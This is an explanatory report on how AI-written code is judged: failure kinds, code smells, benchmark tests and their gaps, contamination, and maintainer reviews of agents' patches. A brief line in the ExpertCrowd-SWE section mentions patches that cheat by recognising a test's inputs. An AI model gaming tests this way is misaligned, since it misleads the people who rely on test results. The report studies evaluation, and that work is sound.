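# Judging AI-Generated Code: Correctness, Repeated Prompting and Code Smells

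## What can be wrong with code an AI assistant writes

A coding assistant uses a large language model to write or change code on request. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, was the first to reach developers in large numbers, and ChatGPT and many others followed. The code they write may stop with an error, return a wrong answer, or solve a different problem from the one the person had. It may also do exactly what the person wanted but be so badly built that every later change takes more work than it should. Anyone deciding whether to keep generated code has to tell these failures apart, because a check that catches one can miss the others.

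### From prompt to code

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, processes a prompt, the text given to a model. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for entries in a fixed vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before, and the software converts them back into text. Nothing in this process runs the code, so a function can have sensible names and tidy indentation and still fail when someone runs it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls such code "plausible by construction" but not correct by construction.

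What happens next depends on the kind of assistant, and above all on who runs the code and where the error messages go.

Autocompletion proposes code while the developer types. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions, the model receives the code around the cursor and snippets from other open files, and its reply appears in the editor as a suggestion, which enters the file only if the developer accepts it. The developer then runs the program and reads any errors. GitHub warns that a suggestion may look valid and still contain a syntax error, do the wrong thing or miss the developer's intent.

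In a chat, the developer asks in ordinary language and gets back code, an explanation or both. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the tool keeps the session's history and can propose a fix from an error message. In plain question-and-answer use, though, the developer still has to run the code and bring any error message back to the chat.

A coding agent is a coding assistant that reads files, edits them and runs commands by itself over many steps. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run them, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents explains that Copilot's cloud agent works in a temporary computing environment and then opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted to the project for review. When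 an agent runs its own code, the error messages go straight back into the model's prompt, and the person may never see them. The agent should therefore catch most crashes before anyone looks at the result, which leaves the reviewer with the faults that produce no error message.

A turn is one user message together with everything the assistant does in response. In a plain chat, that is usually a single reply. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, where a tool call is a command or file edit that the model requests and the surrounding software carries out. A count of prompts can therefore miss a dozen failed attempts within one turn. Any later message from the user is a follow-up prompt, which the software sends to the model together with the earlier messages and tool results. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the largest number of tokens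 the model can handle at once, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost.

### One request, four answers

Suppose a shop keeps its customers in a list and the owner asks an assistant for a Python function that removes duplicate customer records. The owner wants one record per customer. Two records belong to the same customer if they share an email address, and a record without an address should stay, since nobody can tell whose it is. The list might look like this, where `None` marks a missing value:

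```python
customers = [
    {"name": "Ana",    "email": "ana@mail"},
    {"name": "Ana R.", "email": "ana@mail"},
    {"name": "Ben",    "email": None},
    {"name": "Cleo",   "email": None},
]
```

The right result contains Ana, Ben and Cleo. A first possible answer is very short:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    return list(set(customers))
```

This works on a list of numbers because a Python set holds each value only once. But these records are dictionaries, which a set cannot hold, so the program stops with a type error. Crashes like this are the easiest faults to find. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples from public projects and shared ChatGPT conversations. In one conversation, the developer reported that a value was "not iterable", and ChatGPT's fix was to check that the value existed and was a list.

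A second answer runs without complaint:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for c in customers:
        if c["email"] not in seen:
            seen.add(c["email"])
            result.append(c)
    return result
```

The function returns Ana and Ben but omits Cleo, because it treats her missing address as a repeat of Ben's. It works correctly when every customer has an address. Programmers call an unusual input like a missing address an edge case.

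AI-generated code can lack functional correctness, which means that it doesn't do what the request asked. In practice, people judge this with tests. A test calls the function with a chosen input and compares the result with the right one, so the verdict depends on the choice of inputs. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) describes a user who asked a model for a function that reports whether a list contains any duplicates. The model's code compared every element with itself as well as with the others, so it answered "true" for any list that was not empty. It still passed two of its three tests, because "true" was the right answer in those two. The model fixed the code after one follow-up prompt advised it to start the inner loop one position later.

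The next answer counts how often each address occurs:

```python
from collections import Counter

def remove_duplicates(customers):
    count = Counter(c["email"] for c in customers)
    return [c for c in customers
            if c["email"] is None or count[c["email"]] == 1]
```

This version returns Ben and Cleo. It handles missing addresses correctly but drops both of Ana's records because her address occurs twice. That is a defensible reading of "remove duplicates", and it would suit a company that wanted to set doubtful records aside and check them by hand, but it leaves the shop's list without one of its customers.

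Lahiri illustrates the same ambiguity with numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person expects 1, 2, 3, 4 and another expects 1, 3, 4, but a typical model reply keeps one copy of each number for both. A model can repeat this mistake even after writing down the correct requirement. *CoMem* (2026) describes a task that required removing every copy of a repeated item, and three methods in which a model writes notes on its own failures and tries again. With one of these methods, the model's notes stated the requirement correctly, but its program still kept the first copy. *CoMem* promotes a rival method that did solve the task, so the example illustrates the failure without showing how common it is.

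Code can solve a different problem from the one the user intended. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) treats this as a distance between the specification the user had in mind and the one the agent inferred. An assistant can also misread the user's intent by adding something they didn't want. Tufano and colleagues found a developer who had to remove Copilot's code for sorting a poll's options alphabetically "for no reason".

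Whether a misread request shows up as a correctness error depends largely on who writes the tests. If the shop's owner writes a test that includes Ana, the function fails it. If the assistant writes both the function and its tests, the tests may rest on the same misreading and pass.

The last answer gets the shop's list right:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    total = len(customers)
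    seen = []
    result = []
    for c in customers:
        if c["email"] is not None:
            if c["email"] not in seen:
                seen.append(c["email"])
                result.append({"name": c["name"], "email": c["email"]})
        else:
            result.append({"name": c["name"], "email": c["email"]})
    return result
```

This version returns Ana, Ben and Cleo, and it will pass every test of the current request. But suppose the shop later adds a phone number to each record. The line that copies a record appears twice and lists the fields by name, so someone must change both copies. If they change only the first, customers without an email address lose their phone numbers, which are the shop's only way to reach them. This version lacks maintainability, the ease with which people can read, change and extend code.

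In an earlier study that Tufano and colleagues summarise, Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 2,033 programming puzzles and sorted the faults in its code into similar categories: compilation and runtime errors, wrong outputs, style and maintainability problems, and performance problems. They had no separate category for misunderstood intent, probably because a puzzle with a precise statement and ready-made tests leaves little to misunderstand.

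### Code smells, technical debt and static analysers

A code smell is a pattern in working code that suggests it will be hard to read, change or extend. Kent Beck coined the term, and Martin Fowler's 1999 book *Refactoring* made it popular (Bergmann, 2026, *Code smells, explained*). Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. In the chapter they wrote together, Beck and Fowler explain that Fowler knew how to describe the restructuring but wanted something more solid than taste to describe when to start, and Beck proposed smells.

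The shop's last function contains two. The repeated copying line is duplicated code, which stands near the top of Beck and Fowler's list. The variable `total` is an unused variable: the function computes it and never looks at it again, and a later reader will waste time wondering what it is for. It is not on their list, but automatic checking tools report it, and the wider use of the word covers it. A third smell, the long function, is easier to show in outline:

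```python
def import_customers(path):
    # read the file            (40 lines)
    # correct the addresses    (60 lines)
    # remove the duplicates    (30 lines)
    # send a welcome message   (50 lines)
```

Anyone who wants to change the welcome message has to find it in 180 lines and check that nothing above depends on it. Nobody can test the removal of duplicates without also sending messages.

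None of this makes the program return a wrong result, so a smell is a warning rather than a bug. Sometimes the code is fine as it is. A function may be long because it works through a long list of tax rules in order, and splitting it would only make the rules harder to follow. Two identical lines may serve purposes that will soon differ. Beck and Fowler refuse to say how many lines are too many because "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition". An entry on the *Code Smell* page of C2 Wiki, an early programmers' website, describes a smell as only a symptom whose cause someone still has to look for.

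The cost of leaving such problems alone is called technical debt, the extra work that a quick solution creates later. Cutter Consortium's *Ward Cunningham* page traces the comparison with debt to a report that Cunningham, a programmer, wrote in 1992. He argued that a little debt speeds development if the team soon pays it back by rewriting the code, and that all the time people spend on not-quite-right code counts as interest. The shop that keeps the clumsy function saves a few minutes now but has extra work each time a record gains a field.

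When there is too much code to read, people look for smells with a static analyser, a program that checks code against rules without running it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) lists Pylint, Ruff, SonarQube and PMD among the common ones. An analyser needs the kind of fixed threshold that Beck and Fowler declined to give, so the number of smells it reports depends on its rules as well as on the code. Analysers and tests also miss different problems. Pylint can report the unused `total`, which no test would detect, but no general rule about Python will reveal that a shop has lost Ana.

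Code can also be insecure or slow. The clumsy function is slow with many customers because `seen` is a list, which Python searches item by item. If 100,000 customers all have different addresses, it makes about five billion comparisons, where a set would need one quick lookup per customer. Security was among the first things researchers examined. In a 2021 study that Kadam recounts, Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot programming scenarios with a known risk of serious weaknesses, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Many studies of generated code treat security and speed as separate subjects with their own tools. The rest of this report is mainly about correctness and maintainability.

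### What has changed since 2021

The early Copilot studies examined an assistant that suggested a few lines or a single function to a developer. Lahiri describes the developer of that period as the author, who kept control and reviewed each suggestion before accepting it. The standard measure, HumanEval, dates from the same period. It is a collection of short Python tasks with tests, which OpenAI released with Codex, the model behind the first Copilot.

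The strongest models of late 2026 can mostly write functions of that size correctly. Kadam counts HumanEval among the saturated benchmarks, meaning that nearly every current model passes. Even SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real projects, is now saturated, with a best score of 97% by September 2026. A 2021 finding about crashes in short functions is therefore of little use for judging a current agent, while a finding about duplicated code may or may not be as outdated.

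Since 2025, benchmarks have moved to whole repositories, meaning all the files in a project, and to agents that work through long tasks. Some have an agent repeatedly extend its own earlier code. The person's role has also changed, and Lahiri now sees them as a supervisor, or as a mere consumer in "vibe coding", where people accept generated code with little or no review. Drawing on industry reports and developer surveys, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* similarly reports that users often find the correctness of an agent's code less of an obstacle than explaining what they want, steering the agent and checking its work.

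## Checking with tests whether the code is correct

The shop's owner can check all four versions of `remove_duplicates` with one short test:

```python
def test_remove_duplicates():
    result = remove_duplicates(customers)
    assert [c["name"] for c in result] == ["Ana", "Ben", "Cleo"]
```

The `assert` line makes the comparison. On the four customers listed earlier, the first three versions fail and the clumsy fourth one passes. If the list had contained only Ana's two records, the second version would have passed too. Published pass rates depend on the choice of inputs in the same way.

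### From specification to verdict

Researchers compare assistants with benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks that come with tests. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives a specification. In HumanEval this is a function's name with a short description. In SWE-bench it is an issue (a bug report or request that someone posted on GitHub) together with the project's files as they stood before the developers dealt with it.
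2. The model writes the code, either a whole function or a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code.
3. Grading software puts the code into a clean copy of the project and runs hidden tests, which the model did not see while writing.
4. The code passes only if it passes every test. The pass rate is the share of tasks for which this happens.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests for each SWE-bench task. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix and is meant to catch regressions, changes that break something that worked before. The tests come from the project's developers, and their fix is the human-written reference solution used for comparison.

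Grading software can't simply compare a patch with the reference solution, because correct programs can look quite different. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 177 repairs that reviewers had judged correct, 45 of which differed from the developers' own. The paper calls a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests, since passing shows only that the code behaved as expected on the chosen inputs. Even that result is reliable only if the grading software works, and one early repair experiment described in the paper used the patched PHP interpreter to help judge its own test results.

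### Several attempts at one task

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers often ask more than once. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for a task, they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts are correct. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

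The 2021 paper that introduced Codex and HumanEval made this formula standard. OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval's 164 Python tasks by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of them in one attempt. With 100 attempts at each task, it produced at least one correct answer for 70.2%, but the higher rate is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is correct.

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant*, tested ChatGPT on two sets of puzzles from the website LeetCode and on incorrect programs written by students. They wanted to know how it performed on problems that were not in its training data, since earlier studies had mostly used old public ones. ChatGPT did better than earlier systems on common puzzles but performed poorly on new ones, especially those of medium or high difficulty.

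ChatGPT made five attempts to repair each of the students' programs. On average, 60% of the attempts were correct, and 84% of the programs got at least one correct repair. If all the programs had been equally hard, with each attempt 60% likely to succeed, about 99% of them would have got a correct repair. The failures must therefore have clustered on particular programs, where asking again helped little.

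Early benchmarks also had too few tests. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, generated about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and strengthened MBPP, a similar collection. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates on the two benchmarks then fell by 15–20%, so some of the code that had counted as correct was wrong.

### From HumanEval to 97% on real projects

Kadam finds that the strongest models score close to the maximum even on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with EvalPlus's extra tests. Attention moved to SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

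Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard on 1 September 2026 with a score of 97%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 69.0% on the same list. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark.

A score of 97% means that 485 of 500 patches passed the developers' tests. But the developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, long before anyone planned to use them to grade other solutions.

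### Wrong patches that pass

Li and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Resolving one issue required changing the output of `escape()`, which rewrites special characters so that a browser displays them safely. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to undo the escaping first. Django's developers updated both functions. A coding agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` was still written for the old format. Trae's patch passed because the developers' test checked only the output of `escape()`.

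Li and colleagues search for such gaps by making the reference solution slightly wrong and running the developers' tests on the result. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version still passed. In the Django task, the change was in `urlize()`. Their system then has a model write a new test that the reference solution passes and the altered version fails. The new Django test sends text through both functions and checks the final link. Trae's patch fails this test.

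To see why the altered versions got through, they examined 77 of these tasks by hand. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs. In 15, the tests never ran one of the code paths that the fix had changed.

The 77% measures only the tests, because agents might not make the errors that researchers introduce deliberately. Li and colleagues also ran their new tests on patches from ten leading agents, and pass rates fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

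Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a larger effect with a method that has two stages. The first looks for code that the tests never run:

- GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference solution and the developers' tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message.
- A program traces which lines in the same function or class influence the changed lines or depend on them.
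- A coverage tool, which records the lines that a test executes, shows which of these the tests have missed, and GPT-5 writes tests for those.

Running a line of code does not show that it is correct. A test could run every line of the shop's second function and still miss the fault if it only checked that Ana appears once. The second stage therefore has the model write plausible wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch behaves differently from the reference solution. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If a patch that behaves like the reference solution fails a new test, the model loosens that test.

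Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on patches from the thirty highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. The leading agent's pass rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Most of the effect came from the simplest step, GPT-5's initial tests, which alone lowered pass rates by 10.3 points on average. Searching for unexecuted lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and using plausible wrong patches increased it to 14.6.

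The researchers then read 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but not others.

The two studies differ on how much the original tests overstate an agent's success rate. Both include Trae with the model Doubao Seed Code, which scores 78.8% on the original tests. Its score falls by 16.6 points under SWE-ABS and by 6.4 under the tests of Li and colleagues. The 6.4 is probably an underestimate, because Li and colleagues kept new tests for only 211 of the 500 tasks, but some of SWE-ABS's rejections are questionable.

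### Correct patches that fail

One of SWE-ABS's own examples is debatable. It involves a Django issue requesting a new way of passing the password to PostgreSQL, a database system. The reference solution first converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches omitted this conversion and would crash if the password were set as a number, and Yu and colleagues count them as wrong. But the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably consider the conversion either a necessary precaution or an unrequested extra.

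In other cases the new tests were clearly too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose added tests required some peculiarity of the reference solution. They revised or removed these checks, and the count of 2,184 reflects those changes. If the 53 tasks are excluded, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

Developers' original tests can have the same fault. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that o3, one of its models from 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%. Two kinds of fault made up most of this:

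- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of the implementation. One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a solution with any other name failed at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues in one pull request. The benchmark's description covered one of them and its tests covered all three.

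These were tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% is weak evidence about the other 362. Still, OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified to remove such faults, and three reviewers per task had not been enough. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from more varied projects.

OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026, less than five months after giving it. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and five engineers per task then examined separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers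 judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that left out or contradicted what the tests required. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete work passed. The engineers marked tests as checking too little in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark and the agents did so in 4.1%, so even careful reviewers differ on when a test checks enough.

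### Solutions the model has already seen

Later scores on SWE-bench Verified look odd in light of OpenAI's audit. It found faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks, which means about 82 tasks were extremely hard or impossible to pass from the description alone. A model that fails only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks must have passed at least 67 of those. Newer models may be better at predicting the function names a project's developers would choose, and may also have memorized the answers.

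A benchmark is contaminated if a model was trained on its tasks or their solutions. SWE-bench is at risk because its projects are public, including their fixes and release notes. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the information that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and a correct prediction that hidden tests would check for it.

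OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns for each task. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. The probes show that solutions leaked into training, but they don't measure how many points the leak added to the models' scores.

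Testing models on problems written after their training ended is a cleaner check of correctness. Kadam tried ten techniques meant to make generated code more readable, faster or safer. On HumanEval+, one of them lowered the share of correct answers by up to 9.94 percentage points. On problems from programming contests held after all the models had finished training, no technique made a clear difference to correctness. The HumanEval+ results alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that improving code in these ways makes it much less likely to be correct.

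### What current models achieve on new tasks

Newer benchmarks avoid tasks whose fixes have been published. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, with solutions that have never been public. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

Each task has its own weighted checks, and a run can earn partial credit. If a patch lacks something essential, its score is capped. In 14 tasks, the score drops to zero if the patch breaks a basic condition, such as leaving the project's own tests alone. The tests were also tested. The reference solution had to score 100% and the untouched project 0%. For 35 tasks, a different valid solution also had to pass, and for 30, a patch that cheats, for instance by recognising the test's inputs, had to fail.

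Seven models attempted every task five times in October 2026:

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
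| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The average score includes partial credit, so the full-credit column is the one to compare with an ordinary pass rate. The best model earns full credit on about a quarter of its runs. The last two columns show how many tasks each model solves at least once and how many it solves every time, which is the distinction behind pass@k. Claude Opus 5.5 solves more tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solves more tasks every time. Consistency matters more to someone who will ask once and has no good way to check the answer.

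The numbers are low partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks for being difficult for current models. They also have not yet audited how often their checks misjudge the patches that agents submitted. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written tasks, four of the same seven models scored between 71.4% and 72.3%.

A much smaller test on private company code gave similar results. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a best result of 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, on ten tasks from codebases licensed from other businesses.

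### More tests, a second model or a careful reader

Someone judging a single patch has no leaderboard to consult and usually no reference solution to compare it with. They can add tests, have a model write tests, or read the code.

Adding tests helps most where the existing ones are thin. The gaps that Li and colleagues found suggest where to add them. The most common was a missing input, such as a boundary value or an unusual setting. Others were an untested default path, a check on how the result looks but not on what type of object it is, and a test that ran only in a clean environment. In the 211 tasks for which they kept new tests, the developers' tests had executed only 40.8% of the lines around the fix, and the new tests raised this to 51.6%. More tests can't reveal a requirement that the person writing them has misunderstood. All the tests also have to be rerun after every follow-up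 prompt, since a later change can break what passed before.

A model can write tests quickly, but those tests can misjudge code. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 issues and ran them on 82,579 patches that the benchmarks' official tests had already classified as correct or wrong. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the original fault and judged every patch correctly for only 9.2% of the issues, and no other agent did better. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones.

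Strict tests do more harm as assistants improve. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 patches right. Tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates would reject about 45 of the correct patches and 9 of the wrong ones, so five out of six rejections would be mistaken. Lu and colleagues left out issues that were easy to reproduce, so tests should be more accurate in everyday work. Even so, a failure in a model-written test is a reason to check the test as well as the code.

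One of their examples concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the old code and passed with the reference solution, as a good test should. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it required an error when the setting was empty, which wasn't part of the issue. It therefore accepted a wrong patch and rejected a correct one. Wu and colleagues also warn of tests based on the same misreading of the request as the code. Having a different model write the tests from the original request alone should make this less likely, though two models can still misunderstand an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

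Reading the code can catch errors that none of the tests cover. A reader who searched Django for other uses of `escape()` would have found `urlize()` and seen that Trae's patch was incomplete. Reading is also how to judge whether a project should accept working code, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has asked maintainers to do. But readers miss errors too, especially in a patch of several hundred lines across several files. The missing conversion in the PostgreSQL task is easy to overlook when reading, but a single run with a numeric password exposes it.

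## Reviewing whether correct code is good enough to merge

The shop's fourth version of `remove_duplicates` passes its test, but a colleague could reasonably send it back because it copies each record in two places. In an open-source project, maintainers look after the code and decide which pull requests to merge, or add to the main version. In March 2026, METR published a study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of how often maintainers would reject patches that pass a benchmark's tests. The study used tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

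### Asking maintainers

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one was from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one was from pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR counts every patch that fails the tests as one that maintainers would reject, and it used the 31 failing pull requests to check this assumption. These patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid fix for only one task.

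METR put the patches into private copies of the projects on GitHub and didn't tell the reviewers who had written them. The maintainer accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable. Reviewers had no automated checks to run, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

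### Correcting for strict reviewers

A rejection rate for AI code is hard to interpret unless we know how often the same people reject human code. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the developers' own patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the 47 patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their objections were probably about small remaining fixes.

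METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterward. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

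The correction assumes that a good patch from an agent is as likely to get a fussy reviewer as a good patch from a person. It also relies on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. The gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to about 29 at 80%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since their projects contain them. That would make the 68% too high and the corrected gap too large.

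The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them may come from the project or from the reviewer.

### Why they said no

The maintainers sorted their rejections mainly into three categories. "Core functionality" meant that the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant that it damaged another part of the project, and "code quality" meant that it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the third category is about whether working code is good enough to merge. The first two cover errors that the benchmark's tests missed, so part of METR's gap comes from weak tests.

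Acceptance rates and reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more rejected for core functionality. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on that acceptance rate, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

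### One attempt, by older models

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

METR is also cautious about whether the gap is widening, because its data are inconclusive. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, a difference that is significant only at the 10% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the difference reversed.

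The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* criticizes the study for leaving out GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models behind much of the enthusiasm for AI coding at the time. It also reports a comment by Becker, one of the study's researchers, that AI capabilities double every three to six months, fast enough to close even a tenfold gap soon.

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the grading criteria and spent more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A patch scores zero if it misses a "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would insist on. Other criteria, such as readability, only add to the score. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks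 and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on the harder version of the benchmark in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October. Models much stronger than those METR tested still often miss something that maintainers require. But both wrong code and untidy code lower the score, and a language model judges some of the criteria, so the score isn't directly comparable with METR's 24.2 points.

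In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models write cleaner code. They ran two static analysers on patches that had passed their tests, comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2. In each pair, the newer model solved more tasks, but the analysers found no clear difference on the tasks both models solved. This is weak evidence that newer models' code is no cleaner, because the typical patch changed only three to seven lines, which leaves little room for poorly written code.

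De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that 80% of the pull requests he receives for SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, involve AI. He writes that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right in about a year.

### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues. Other researchers have examined real decisions using AIDev, a collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub between January and August 2025, so their results also concern older models.

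*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 such pull requests. The share was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. These rates are far higher than the acceptance rate among METR's reviewers, probably because developers give agents suitable tasks and discard the worst results before opening a pull request.

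Ehsani and colleagues also read 600 rejected pull requests to find out what had gone wrong. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, did the same for 353. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. Grouped into broad classes, the agents' rejections look like this:

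| Study | Rejected agent pull requests | Faults in the code | Other or unclear reasons | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 2% | 29% | 69% |

The first row doesn't add up to 100% because 38 pull requests had disappeared from GitHub. The figure for faults in the last row is low because Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion, while the other two teams also counted failed automated checks, such as a broken build.

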